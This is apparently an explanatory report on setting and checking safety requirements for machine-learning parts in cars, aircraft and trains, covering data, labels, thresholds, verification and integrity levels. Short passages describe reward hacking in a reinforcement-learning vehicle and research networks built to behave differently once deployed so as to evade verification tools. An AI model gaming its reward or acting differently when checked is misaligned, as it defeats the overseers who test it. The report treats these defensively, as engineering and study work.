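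Δv = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture; otherwise Δv = 1 − VIF.

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing quality score. It is 1 for a picture as good as the original and approaches 0 as the picture degrades.

The limit for each alteration is the Δv at which people's accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For frost, this limit was 0.84. The model is then required to be at least as accurate on pictures with frost up to 0.84 as on the originals. A second requirement, with a limit of 0.91, concerns whether the model keeps giving the same answer, so engineers can test it without labelled pictures.

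None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. The best model lost 0.2 percentage points of accuracy under frost, while another, tested on smaller images, lost 5.3.

The method replaces an arbitrary limit with a measured one, but it has restrictions:

- **It is relative.** A model that recognises 60% of cars in clear pictures passes if it still recognises 60% under frost, so engineers need an absolute requirement as well.
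- **It averages.** The researchers looked for the level of frost at which people begin to fail, but they test the model on all levels up to that limit together. Good results in light frost can partly hide bad ones near the limit.
- **The limits do not transfer.** On a collection of smaller, blurrier pictures, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. A car maker would have to repeat the experiment with pictures from its own camera.
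- **It needs the original.** A car on a frosty morning has no frost-free copy of the scene, so it cannot calculate Δv to decide whether conditions are still within the limit.

Human vision is also not a safety limit in itself. Drivers who can't see far in fog are supposed to slow down, and a car that sees no better has to do the same.

### The edges of a flight envelope

When a model's inputs are a few measured quantities, engineers can specify its operating domain as numerical ranges. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) does this for aviation, in support of a planned industry standard. In its example, the domain of a learned component for take-off runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above.

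The model's domain starts at sea level because the developers have too little data from airports below it. The component must still operate at those airports, for instance by switching to a conventional function. Without separate domains for the model and the component, nobody would be responsible for covering the airports that the model's domain excludes.

Kaakai and colleagues then classify the data the model might meet:

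| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One quantity at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Several quantities at their limits | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at 1,300 ft below sea level |
| Inlier | Moved into the domain by a data error | 20,000 ft recorded as 2,000 ft |
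| Novelty | Within the stated ranges, but the ranges omit something important | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

The model must behave correctly on nominal data, edge cases and feasible corner cases. Developers must keep outliers, inliers and novelties out of the training data. In operation, a range check can catch outliers. Inliers look normal, so a range check misses them, but a comparison with a different sensor might catch them. Novelties are the hardest to detect, because a monitor would need a quantity that the specification left out. The main defence is to identify the right quantities during development.

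The categories are useful for cameras too. The BSI table has no row for snow, so a stop sign in falling snow could count as "no rain, no fog" and be treated as nominal data. The numerical method works less well for images, because engineers can set ranges for brightness or blur, but no range of pixel values separates a pedestrian from a statue.

### Five data requirements for a stop sign

In the BSI example, the data requirements follow from the model's performance requirement and the table of conditions. Hawkins groups them under four properties. Relevance means that the data match the vehicle and its surroundings. Accuracy concerns the labels, balance the number of examples of each type of sign, and completeness the conditions in which the signs appear. The project used about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 types of sign.

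| Property | Requirement | How the project checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images are representative of those from the vehicle's camera | The original camera differed but had comparable performance and the same resolution |
| Relevance | All signs in the images are signs found on UK roads | The team removed irrelevant German signs |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something obscures part of it | The team trained its labellers and inspected a random sample |
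| Balance | The number of images is equal for every sign in the UK regulations | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one type and discarded surplus speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | The data represent every viable combination in the table of conditions | The team compared the images with the table and added synthetic ones, because heavy rain was too rare |

Some of these checks are weaker than the requirements. Hawkins explains that the first requirement includes the camera's position on the vehicle, but the check covers only performance and resolution. Removing German signs satisfies the second requirement without adding any British ones. This leaves the balance requirement unmet, since the UK regulations contain far more than 43 signs. Merging the wildlife warnings is reasonable if the car reacts to all of them the same way, but the team should then change the requirement to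 match.

The accuracy requirement sets no maximum size for a box, so a labeller could satisfy it by drawing every box around the entire image. An earlier study that Hawkins co-wrote prevents this by requiring boxes to be at most 10% larger than necessary.

### A dataset that failed its requirements

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) considers a car that drives in the UK in daylight and must stop if someone is on a crossing. Its detection component must identify pedestrians from 50 m away, locate them to within 50 cm, and miss each one in no more than one image in five. From these conditions and performance requirements, the paper derives 14 data requirements and compares them with JAAD, a public collection of street videos from North America and Eastern Europe.

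JAAD met the requirements on image format and camera position. It fell short on most of the rest:

- **Crossings.** It contains no British locations and no pelican crossings, a British type with traffic lights.
- **People.** The researchers found no disabled people, too little variety in skin colour, nobody running and nobody with an umbrella.
- **Conditions.** It has snow and rain but no fog and no sunset.
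- **Distance.** Most pedestrians are much closer than 50 m.
- **Wear.** No images show the effects of a damaged or ageing camera.
- **Labels.** Nothing documents how anyone checked the boxes.

A recall figure measured on JAAD would not have shown any of this. The gap in distance is probably the most serious, because the detector's performance depended heavily on pedestrians' apparent size. In the study, its miss rate for unobstructed pedestrians, averaged over a range of confidence settings, was 8% for those 100 to 200 pixels tall and 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall. If the car's camera has a horizontal field of view of 50 degrees, an adult 50 m away is about 47 pixels tall, which is smaller than any pedestrian in those results.

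Gauerhof and colleagues assume that the car travels at 60 km/h and slows by 20 km/h every second when it brakes comfortably. It would then stop in 3 seconds and about 25 m, half the 50 m they give. The other 25 m would allow 1.5 seconds for detection and reaction. If the car needed only half a second, detection could start at about 33 m, where the same adult would be about 70 pixels tall. An error in the braking calculation therefore changes which images the team has to collect.

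### 74,304 cells

The completeness requirement in the BSI example is more demanding than it sounds, because the table allows 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations of conditions. With 43 types of sign, that makes 74,304 cells to fill. Even if no two of the project's 52,000 images fell into the same cell, at least 22,000 cells would be empty. The fifth of the images that the team set aside for internal testing could fill at most 14% of the cells.

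Real collections are much more uneven. If fog, darkness and obscured signs each occur independently in 5% of images, all three occur together in 1 image in 8,000, or about six images out of 52,000, spread over 43 types of sign. Hawkins singles out this combination as one of the difficult ones. One image in a cell also doesn't show that the detector works there, so the true requirement is some multiple of 74,304.

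Counting only "viable" combinations reduces the number. Kaakai and colleagues, for example, exclude Mach 0 at 15,000 feet because no runway is that high. For the stop sign, engineers might rule out glare in the dark and glare in medium or high fog. That would halve the combinations to 864 and the cells to 37,152, but there would still be only 1.4 images per cell. The exclusions also need justification, since oncoming headlights can cause glare at night even though low sun can't. The BSI example does not list the viable combinations.

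Another option, familiar from software testing, is to cover every pair of levels instead of every full combination. The table contains 183 such pairs, or 7,869 with the types of sign included. Each image covers 15 pairs, so 52,000 evenly spread images would give about 99 images for each of the 7,869 pairs. The data may still contain no images of difficult combinations of three, such as fog, darkness and obscuration, but engineers can add those by hand, as Hawkins does for the verification data.

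Synthetic images can fill cells directly. The BSI project added fog with simple mathematical models and used generative AI for glare and rain, then inspected random samples of the AI's output. In principle, a team could turn one clear photograph into 64 versions, one for each combination of rain, fog and glare, but all would show the same sign on the same street and so reveal little about other signs.

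The artificial weather may also differ from real weather. If developers use the same haze formula for training and testing, the detector can learn to undo the formula and still fail in real fog. A modest set of real foggy images, kept only for testing, would reveal this. Without one, a full table shows only that the detector can handle simulated fog.

### Balanced for training, realistic for testing

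If the training data contain one wildlife warning sign for every thousand speed limit signs, a learning algorithm can give the warnings almost no weight, so developers balance the data. Test data, however, must reflect how often each condition occurs on the road, because they are used to estimate how often the detector will fail there.

Suppose a detector misses 2% of signs in clear weather and 20% in fog, and 1% of the signs on the car's routes appear in fog. If half the test images show fog, the measured miss rate is 11%, but the rate on the car's routes would be about 2.2%.

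The error goes the other way for false reports. Suppose a detector finds 95% of stop signs and wrongly reports one in 1% of the images without any. If half the test images contain a stop sign, its precision is 99%. If only one image in 200 does, as might happen on the road, the same detector's precision is 32%. The 0.90 required of the stop-sign detector depends on precision, so it means little unless the requirement also states what share of the images contain a stop sign.

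Hawkins writes that balance is undesirable in verification data, but the explanation that follows is instead about adding extreme conditions and difficult combinations. Those additions make the test harder than driving on the road, so the result no longer estimates the failure rate in use.

A team can have both if it records the conditions of every test image, collects enough images of each condition and then weights each condition's miss rate, as Herd and colleagues do. In the fog example, 5,000 images of each kind give a better estimate for fog than 10,000 typical images, of which only 100 would be foggy. The weights for rare conditions are still hard to estimate.

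### What wrong labels hide

Developers count a detector's errors by comparing its answers with the labels. Suppose a detector is wrong on 10 of 10,000 test images, and the labels are wrong on another 100. Its answers will differ from the labels on about 110 images, so its error rate appears to be 1.1% instead of 0.1%. For a detector that makes twice as many errors, the answers would differ on about 120. To tell these detectors apart, the developers would have to know the number of wrong labels to within a few images.

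Experts can recheck the 110 disagreements, which is far cheaper than relabelling everything. That works if the detector and the labellers make mistakes on different images, but small or faded signs are hard for both. Consider a test set with 10,000 real signs:

| | Signs with a label | Signs the labellers overlooked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector finds the sign | 9,750 | 50 | 9,800 |
| Detector misses the sign | 50 | 150 | 200 |

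The true miss rate is 2%, but the measured rate is 50 out of 9,800, or 0.5%. The 50 signs that the detector found but the labels omit count as false reports until an expert corrects the labels. The detector and the labels both missed the other 150, so these never show up as disagreements, and rechecking disagreements leaves the measured rate at 0.5%. To find them, the team needs a source with different weaknesses, such as a surveyed map of signs.

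A requirement on label accuracy should therefore follow from the error rate that the labels will help to verify. If the detector may miss 1 sign in 1,000, labels with an error rate of 1 in 100 are useless without correction. Random inspection, the check in the BSI example, also has to cover enough labels. If inspectors find no errors in 300 labels, the true error rate could still be 1% (at 95% confidence). To show that it is no higher than 0.1%, they would have to check about 3,000 labels without finding an error.

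The position of a box matters as well. Gauerhof and colleagues let labellers draw boxes up to 10% too tall. With a box 10% too tall, a system that estimated distance from box height would place a pedestrian who is 50 m away at 45.5 m. This 4.5 m error is nine times the 50 cm that the component requirement allows. Their car has a stereo camera, which can measure distance by other means, but the boxes alone would not be enough evidence that it met the requirement.

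### Treating the dataset as a safety product

ISO/PAS 8800 gives datasets a lifecycle like that of any other safety-related part: requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance, with a safety analysis alongside. A dataset can pass verification against its written requirements and still fail validation. Maintenance covers changes such as new types of vehicle or road sign. Each data requirement must be traceable to a safety requirement for the AI system.

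A dataset safety analysis looks for "insufficiencies" in the data that could cause the AI system to violate its requirements. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how to apply four established methods to this analysis. In one of these, HAZOP, engineers combine guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" with each feature of the data. For the stop sign, "less" combined with "images at dusk" suggests that the detector may miss signs at dusk. The countermeasure is a new data requirement, such as a minimum number of dusk images for each type of sign. A fault tree instead starts from a missed sign and works back to possible gaps in the data.

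The analysis also uses a list of desirable properties, such as the nine given by Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence means information must not leak from the training data into the test data. This requirement is easy to violate with video, because neighbouring images are almost identical. If the German collection contains several images of the same physical sign, randomly setting aside 20% of the images of each sign type for testing would put some signs in both sets, and the detector could score well by memorising them.

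Training and test data may need to be separated by location as well as by video. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues cite a study of two well-known driving datasets whose training and test data cover the same places. When researchers separated the data by location, the performance of map-building models dropped significantly.

The paper's sample requirements show how far practice is from theory. One requires at least 10,000 fully labelled images. A set of 11,000 with only 9,500 labelled correctly fails the test, but 10,000 labelled pictures of one empty street would pass. The paper says reviewers should confirm that the number is statistically adequate for the domain, but does not show how. Another requirement rejects pictures of pedestrians who are more than 70% hidden. This removes difficult cases without requiring any partly hidden pedestrians, whereas Gauerhof and colleagues ask for a sufficient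 range of occlusion. The test cases also distinguish pedestrians who are 69.9% hidden from those who are 70.1% hidden, which few human labellers could do.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will impose similar duties on developers of high-risk AI systems. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It sets no numerical limits, so developers would still need a derivation like the one described above.

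The article does not apply yet. It was originally due to apply to many systems from 2 August 2026, but amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies should have the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties begin.

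The article largely does not apply directly to cars and aircraft. The Act leaves them to their own sectors' legislation, in which the EU has to take the requirements into account.

Checking whether a detector works equally well for everyone can reveal problems like the one Gauerhof and colleagues found with skin colour, but it may require sensitive data about the people in the images. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, reports that one of the amendments, a new Article 4a, permits the use of such data to address bias. Developers may use the data only where this is strictly necessary and anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough.

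## What can be required of the algorithm and its training?

Two teams that train on the same images of road signs can still deliver very different detectors. One may pick a network that is too slow for the car's computer, or train it to treat a missed sign as no worse than a false one. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore requires developers to justify that the type of AI they select is capable of meeting its safety requirements. Requirements can also cover how the team trains the model and how the model runs in the car:

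| What to specify | Need in the whole system | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | The required performance is within reach | Compare several types on the same internal test data |
| Weights in the loss function | Fewer of the errors that do most harm | Count each kind of error separately |
| Training procedure | The team can trace and repeat a result | Retrain from the log and compare |
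| Confidence scores | The car acts when the real risk justifies it | Compare the scores with how often the reports are right |
| Response time | The car can stop in time | Measure the slowest response on the car's own computer |
| Memory | The car does not lose track of objects | Test with the largest expected number of objects |
| Conversion to the car's hardware | Earlier test results still apply | Run both versions on the same inputs |

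### A threshold from the cost of errors

Engineers have to decide how confident the detector must be before the car stops. Suppose a missed stop sign leads to a serious injury once in 500 cases and a false stop once in 10,000, so a miss is 20 times as harmful. Suppose also that the detector gives each place a calibrated score, meaning that 30% of the places scored 30%, for example, have a sign.

If the probability of a sign is p, driving on has an expected harm of 20p and stopping has an expected harm of 1 − p, measured in false stops. Stopping is better when

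20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21, which is about 4.8%.

The table below applies this to 200,000 places, of which 1,000 have a stop sign. All the figures are invented.

| Score | Places | Places with a sign | Harm if the car stops | Harm if it drives on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 | 720 | 80 | 14,400 |
| 30% | 600 | 180 | 420 | 3,600 |
| 6% | 1,000 | 60 | 940 | 1,200 |
| 3% | 1,000 | 30 | 970 | 600 |
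| 0.005% | 196,600 | 10 | 196,590 | 200 |

The car should stop in the first three groups and drive on in the other two, for a total harm of 2,240. With a threshold of 50%, the total would be 5,680.

Even the best threshold may not be good enough. This one produces 1,440 false stops and only 960 correct ones. If the car passes 20 such places an hour, the total harm is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ serious injuries per hour, roughly 150 times the rate for human drivers in BMW's example. To meet the target, the engineers would need a better detector or would have to rely more on the rest of the car.

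The calculation also fails if the scores are not calibrated, which is likely after training on balanced data. The scores reflect how common signs were in training. If half the training images contain a stop sign but only one place in 200 has one, a score of 91% corresponds to a true probability of 4.8%. If the car stopped at every score above 4.8%, it would stop at places where the chance of a sign was only 1 in 4,000. Developers can correct the scores for this difference and then check them on data with a realistic share of signs.

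Another option is to build the costs into the loss function, the formula for the model's error that training tries to minimise. A common one for yes-or-no answers, with a weight w on missed signs, is

L = −w · y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p),

where y is 1 if there is a sign and 0 if there is not, and p is the model's score. With w = 20, the ideal score for a place with a true probability of 4.8% is exactly 50%, so a threshold of 50% becomes the right one. An engineer who also lowered the threshold to 4.8% would count the harm twice, and the car would stop whenever the chance of a sign exceeded about 1 in 400. A requirement should therefore specify the weight and the threshold together.

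### How the BSI example chose its model

For the stop-sign detector, Hawkins selects YOLO, the family of detectors used in the braking simulations, because developers had already used it successfully in automated driving. Training starts from the network of an autonomous truck. This approach, called transfer learning, saves time and computing costs. Two techniques then improve performance: mix-up, which blends pairs of training images, and a schedule that varies how strongly each training step changes the model. A development log records each choice, the reason for it and the improvement that followed. Paterson and colleagues add that a team using a new combination of techniques must show that the techniques still work together.

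The report justifies reusing the truck's network by the similarity of the driving scenes, but the data requirements apply only to the new images. If the truck's training data had wrong labels or no images of fog, the new model could inherit the weakness without anyone on the project having seen those data. A requirement on transfer learning should also cover the earlier data, or call for tests for weaknesses the model may have inherited.

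Training involves chance, so every run produces a different model. In the BSI example, developers train many candidates and keep those that meet the model requirements on the internal test data. They then select one that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other candidate makes fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other.

Several candidates usually pass that test, and the team has to choose between them by comparing how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose one candidate misses 30 signs and makes 1,700 false stops, while another misses 20 and makes 2,000. The second is better only if a missed sign is more than 30 times as harmful as a false stop. Hawkins asks the team to consider how each error affects the vehicle and to record the justification, but does not give a ratio.

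Choosing the best of many candidates also makes it look better than it is. If 50 candidates each truly miss 5% of signs, and their errors on a test with 1,000 signs are independent, the best will typically appear to miss about 3.5%. This is one reason developers don't see the verification data under AMLAS.

### From the workstation to the car

Developers rarely run a model in the car exactly as they trained it. In the example from Paterson and colleagues, the developers train the model with the software library TensorFlow, but the car's computer needs a lighter version of the library, TensorFlow Lite. The conversion stores the model's weights less precisely, which can make the model perform worse. The developers therefore have to repeat the verification on the car's hardware and show that the component still meets its three requirements.

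The converted model can have the same miss rate as the original but miss different signs. If each misses 40 of 1,000 signs, they could miss 80 different signs between them, and an analysis of the original's failures would then cover none of the signs the car misses. A stricter requirement would limit how many answers may change in the conversion.

The limit on response time comes from the braking calculation, since every extra tenth of a second adds 1.4 m to the stopping distance at 50 km/h. The limit should apply to the slowest response, because some detectors take longer when a scene contains many objects. Memory can also run short in these scenes. Hawkins notes that the car's database of surrounding objects has a finite capacity, so the software has to merge or discard some. Someone must specify which objects it may discard, or it could discard the stop sign at a crowded junction.

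### Partial specifications

Even without a full definition of a stop sign, engineers can specify some things that every correct detector must do. For example, brightening an image of a stop sign slightly must not make the detector classify it as a speed limit sign. Similarly, a model that predicts how long an aircraft part will last must never predict a longer life because the part is more worn. These partial specifications must hold for every input in a stated range, but they do not define the whole task. Developers can penalise violations during training, test for them afterwards, or check for some of them in operation.

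*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) presents Nomos, a language for writing such properties. A precondition specifies how several inputs are related, program code runs the model on them, and a postcondition specifies how the outputs must be related. The brightness property compares two inputs, while one of the paper's examples, for a simulated lunar lander, involves 20. A team can run comparisons like the one for brightness on large numbers of images without labelling them.

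Partial specifications, such as requiring the same output at every brightness, can't replace a limit on the miss rate. A detector that never reports anything meets that requirement but misses everything it should detect.

### What formal verification can prove

A test checks some of the inputs in a range, whereas formal verification uses mathematics to cover all of them. Suppose a tiny network computes y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5), and y must never be negative for x between 0 and 1. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5. A tool can prove only that y is at least −0.5 from these limits, so it splits the range in two at x = 0.5. For x up to 0.5, the second term is zero, so y cannot be negative. For x from 0.5 upwards, the first term is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 0.5, so y cannot be negative there either.

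The leading tools do this for much larger networks, where the number of splits can become unmanageable. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far they have got. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, by proving the property or finding a counterexample. Some of its results were:

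| Network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | Limits on the advice to pilots over ranges of five inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | Small input changes, wear and expected ranges | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | Same answer after changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
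| Simplified YOLO detector | Still finds the object after small pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Classifier of indoor objects | Same answer after tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifiers of road signs | Same answer after pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 in the previous competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Participants vote on which sets to include, so the 94% figure is not an estimate for industrial models in general.

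For ACAS Xu, the proofs are close to what a safety engineer wants, because five numbers describe the situation and the ranges have a physical meaning. Verification is also useful when a property fails. In a separate set of problems, several tools refuted all 50 monotonicity properties (rules that an output may only rise, or only fall, as an input rises) for ACAS Xu networks. A team that got this result would have to repair the network or reconsider the property.

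Image models are harder to cover with proofs. Size alone no longer rules out a proof, since one exists for the 138-million-parameter classifier, but the ranges these proofs cover are often minute. In the indoor test, they include camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre. The YOLO detector works on images of only 52 × 52 pixels. No tool proved any property of the road-sign classifiers, although the most accurate one recognised 96% of German test signs. Those networks reduce most of their weights to +1 or −1, so the result may not apply to ordinary detectors.

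Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but accuracy falls when the proofs must cover a wider range of changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, one network was trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. It was right on 84% of the test images and provably right under any such change on 66%. Another network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, was right on 57% and provably right on 35%.

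A proof about an image also covers only variations of that image. The BSI example uses DeepCert, a method that can prove that adding haze up to a certain level will not change a classifier's answer for any image in the verification set. The proof does not extend to new images, such as those of other stop signs on the road.

A proof about a network does not necessarily cover the software in the car. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes networks built to detect such differences and behave differently once deployed. Every verification tool tested failed to catch this. Because the networks were designed for this purpose, the experiment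 does not indicate how often an ordinary network would violate a proven property, but it does mean that a proof should refer to the converted model and the arithmetic of the car's computer.

Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer in the main track that the organisers scored as incorrect. Ladner and colleagues want to require proofs that a separate program can check, but describe this as a longer-term goal.

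### When a reward replaces the labels

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. Developers don't label the right actions, so they have to express what they want through the reward and the training environment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to this kind of learning and calls the result AMLAS-RL.

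Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and eight zones that could damage its goods. It must arrive before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide in no more than 10% of missions. The model controls the whole vehicle, so the component requirements apply to the model unchanged.

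The data requirements change more. They now apply to the simulator, which must reproduce the vehicle's physics, cover its operating conditions and generate realistic sensor signals. Plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three datasets. The training plan, for example, places every object at random and ends each attempt after 500 time steps.

The reward then turns the requirements into numbers. The vehicle gains points for getting closer to the goal, loses 0.1 for each time step in an unsafe zone and loses 10 for a collision. The penalty for one collision therefore equals the penalty for 100 steps in an unsafe zone. The reward does not include the limit of 20 steps, since the penalty for the 21st step is the same as for the first.

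The formulas also show how easily such a translation goes wrong. As printed, the reward subtracts a negative cost, so collisions would increase it. The formal version of the requirements swaps the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so it requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that both errors are misprints and the software was correct.

| | Requirement | 500 random missions | 250 missions starting near the obstacle |
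|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random tests but failed two requirements when it started close to the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise revisiting all three plans. They also used model checking, which calculates the probability of each outcome from a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle. Its results resembled those of the random tests and did not reveal the weakness.

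Even the pass in the random missions is doubtful. The requirement on unsafe zones sets a limit for every mission, but the test measures an average, and many missions could exceed 20 steps even with an average of 15.5. With only 500 missions, the true success rate could also plausibly be 57%.

A model may also earn its reward in a way that nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, the delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could endanger its goods. Tests therefore have to check directly whether the model meets the safety requirements, regardless of how much reward it earns. If dangerous behaviour remains, engineers can add a shield, a separate function that replaces a dangerous action with a predefined safe one.

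### Which explanations the standards ask for

Safety documents also call for evidence about why a model behaves as it does. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale et al., 2026) derives 19 criteria for explanations at seven stages of a system's life from AMLAS, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. To identify hazards, engineers need a causal chain from an input condition to dangerous behaviour, with the size of the effect. Monitoring during operation needs a warning signal fast enough to use. After an incident, investigators have to locate the fault and distinguish its root cause from its symptoms.

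Popular explanation methods often do not produce a chain of causes. SHAP, the most frequent method in a survey of 84 papers on automated driving, ranks inputs by their contribution to an output. In one failure that the researchers examined, SHAP ranked the actual cause, a change in brightness, eighth. Even a more accurate ranking would not show how one cause led to another. Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that only causal methods, such as a graph of which variables influence which, can meet their criteria for hazard identification, data management and incident investigation.

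The conclusion depends on two interpretive choices, which the paper states explicitly. Where a standard requires causes, the paper requires evidence of what would happen if someone changed the input, and does not accept a correlation. Where a standard requires developers to identify weaknesses in a dataset, the paper expects the explanation to show which triggering conditions are under-represented. It acknowledges that other readings would make the criteria more neutral between methods. Engineers can also supply a chain of causes themselves, with a fault tree or a controlled experiment, so a standard that requires the chain does not necessarily require a tool that outputs one.

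The criteria assess only the type of explanation, so a causal graph with wrong arrows still gets full marks. Priyadershi and colleagues tried the methods on a learned driving model with 1,996 video clips and seven kinds of image disturbance. Their causal graph linked brightness, darkness and noise to changes in the car's planned path but left out fog, rain, motion blur and blocked sensors. A simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips showed effects for all seven.

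A requirement for explanations therefore also needs to set a minimum accuracy. One possible check is to introduce a known disturbance and see whether the method identifies it. In the researchers' own benchmark, a learned diagnosis was correct about 30% of the time, no better than always choosing the most common answer.

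## How does the level of risk decide what counts as sufficient?

Pai's sign detector for taxiing aircraft is allowed to miss 2 in 10,000 signs, while BMW's traffic-jam car is allowed to fail to brake for only 1 in 2 million blocked lanes. Both limits depend on what happens after a failure. Pilots look out for no-entry signs anyway, but BMW's driver may look away from the road, so the car must fail far less often.

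Risk also determines the integrity or assurance level, a grade that sets how rigorously a team must develop a part and how much evidence it must produce. At higher grades, for example, people independent of the developers must check more of the work.

### Levels for cars, aircraft and trains

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S1 (light injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones), and exposure from E1 (a very rare situation) to E4 (a common one). Controllability runs from C1 (more than 99% of drivers could prevent the harm) to C3 (fewer than 90% could).

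A table in the standard converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which follows from their sum. S3, E4 and C3 add up to 10, which gives ASIL D, the strictest level. Each point less lowers the level by one step, and at 6 or below, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. BMW's blocked lane is S3, E2 and C3, which add up to 8, so it gets ASIL B.

Civil aviation starts from severity alone. The worst credible effect of a failure determines both a development assurance level (DAL) and a limit on the failure's probability per flight hour. When engineers judge that effect, they consider whether the crew could cope. Railways attach a range of hourly hazard rates to each safety integrity level (SIL), as *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* sets out in a paper from the train maker Alstom (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026).

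| | Car: sum of ratings | Aircraft: worst effect, limit per flight hour | Rail: hazards per hour and function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | ASIL D: 10 | DAL A: catastrophic, 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4: 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| | ASIL C: 9 | DAL B: hazardous, 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3: 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| | ASIL B: 8 | DAL C: major, 10⁻⁵ | SIL 2: 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| | ASIL A: 7 | DAL D: minor, 10⁻³ | SIL 1: 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Lightest | QM: 6 or less | DAL E: no safety effect, no limit | Below SIL 1: 10⁻⁵ or more |

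The rows rank the levels within each industry, but levels in the same row are not necessarily equivalent. On the Copenhagen metro, the vehicle doors are SIL 3 and the interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, is SIL 4. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues translate SIL 4 as one failure every 100,000 years, but that is the strict end of a range that starts at about 11,000 years. They add that railways do not currently use AI for safety-critical functions, partly because models typically aim for an accuracy of only 80% to 99%. These figures can't be compared directly with a SIL, because accuracy is measured per input and a SIL is defined by hazards per hour. A detector with 99% accuracy that processes ten images a second makes 360 errors an hour, and how many of them become hazards depends on the rest of the train.

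A calculated failure limit can also suggest a stricter grade than the one the function receives. BMW's car meets a blocked lane 0.02 times an hour and is allowed to fail in 5 × 10⁻⁷ of those cases, so the limit is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. On the rail scale that would be SIL 3, the second-strictest of four levels, but the braking function is rated ASIL B, the second-least strict of four. Werling and colleagues explain that ISO 26262 does not let a team derive the ASIL from a calculated limit. The team has to use the three ratings, which are much coarser. A team that only developed the braking function to ASIL B would have no reason to aim for 1 failure in 2 million cases.

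### Why a learned part may need both

Aircraft hardware has to meet both requirements, but only the grade applies to conventional software. When engineers calculate the failure probability of a digital function, they count failures of the computer and its inputs but not errors in the code. According to Werling and colleagues, this is because no statistical method for validating software reliability is widely accepted, so the industry relies on development methods that have worked in past projects.

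A learned part still makes errors even after careful development, so a grade can't replace an error rate. Pai expects aviation authorities to require a numerical limit as well. That limit would not be enough on its own, because the reliability of a measured error rate depends on the labels and test data, and their quality depends on how carefully the team worked.

A 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, outlined how the two might fit together. Developers list the ways the component can fail, choose metrics that reflect those failures, and convert the measured values into failure probabilities. They add a margin for the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's error on the data used to build it and its error on new data. Then they work out how the processing after the model changes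 the result, and look for operating conditions in which errors cluster.

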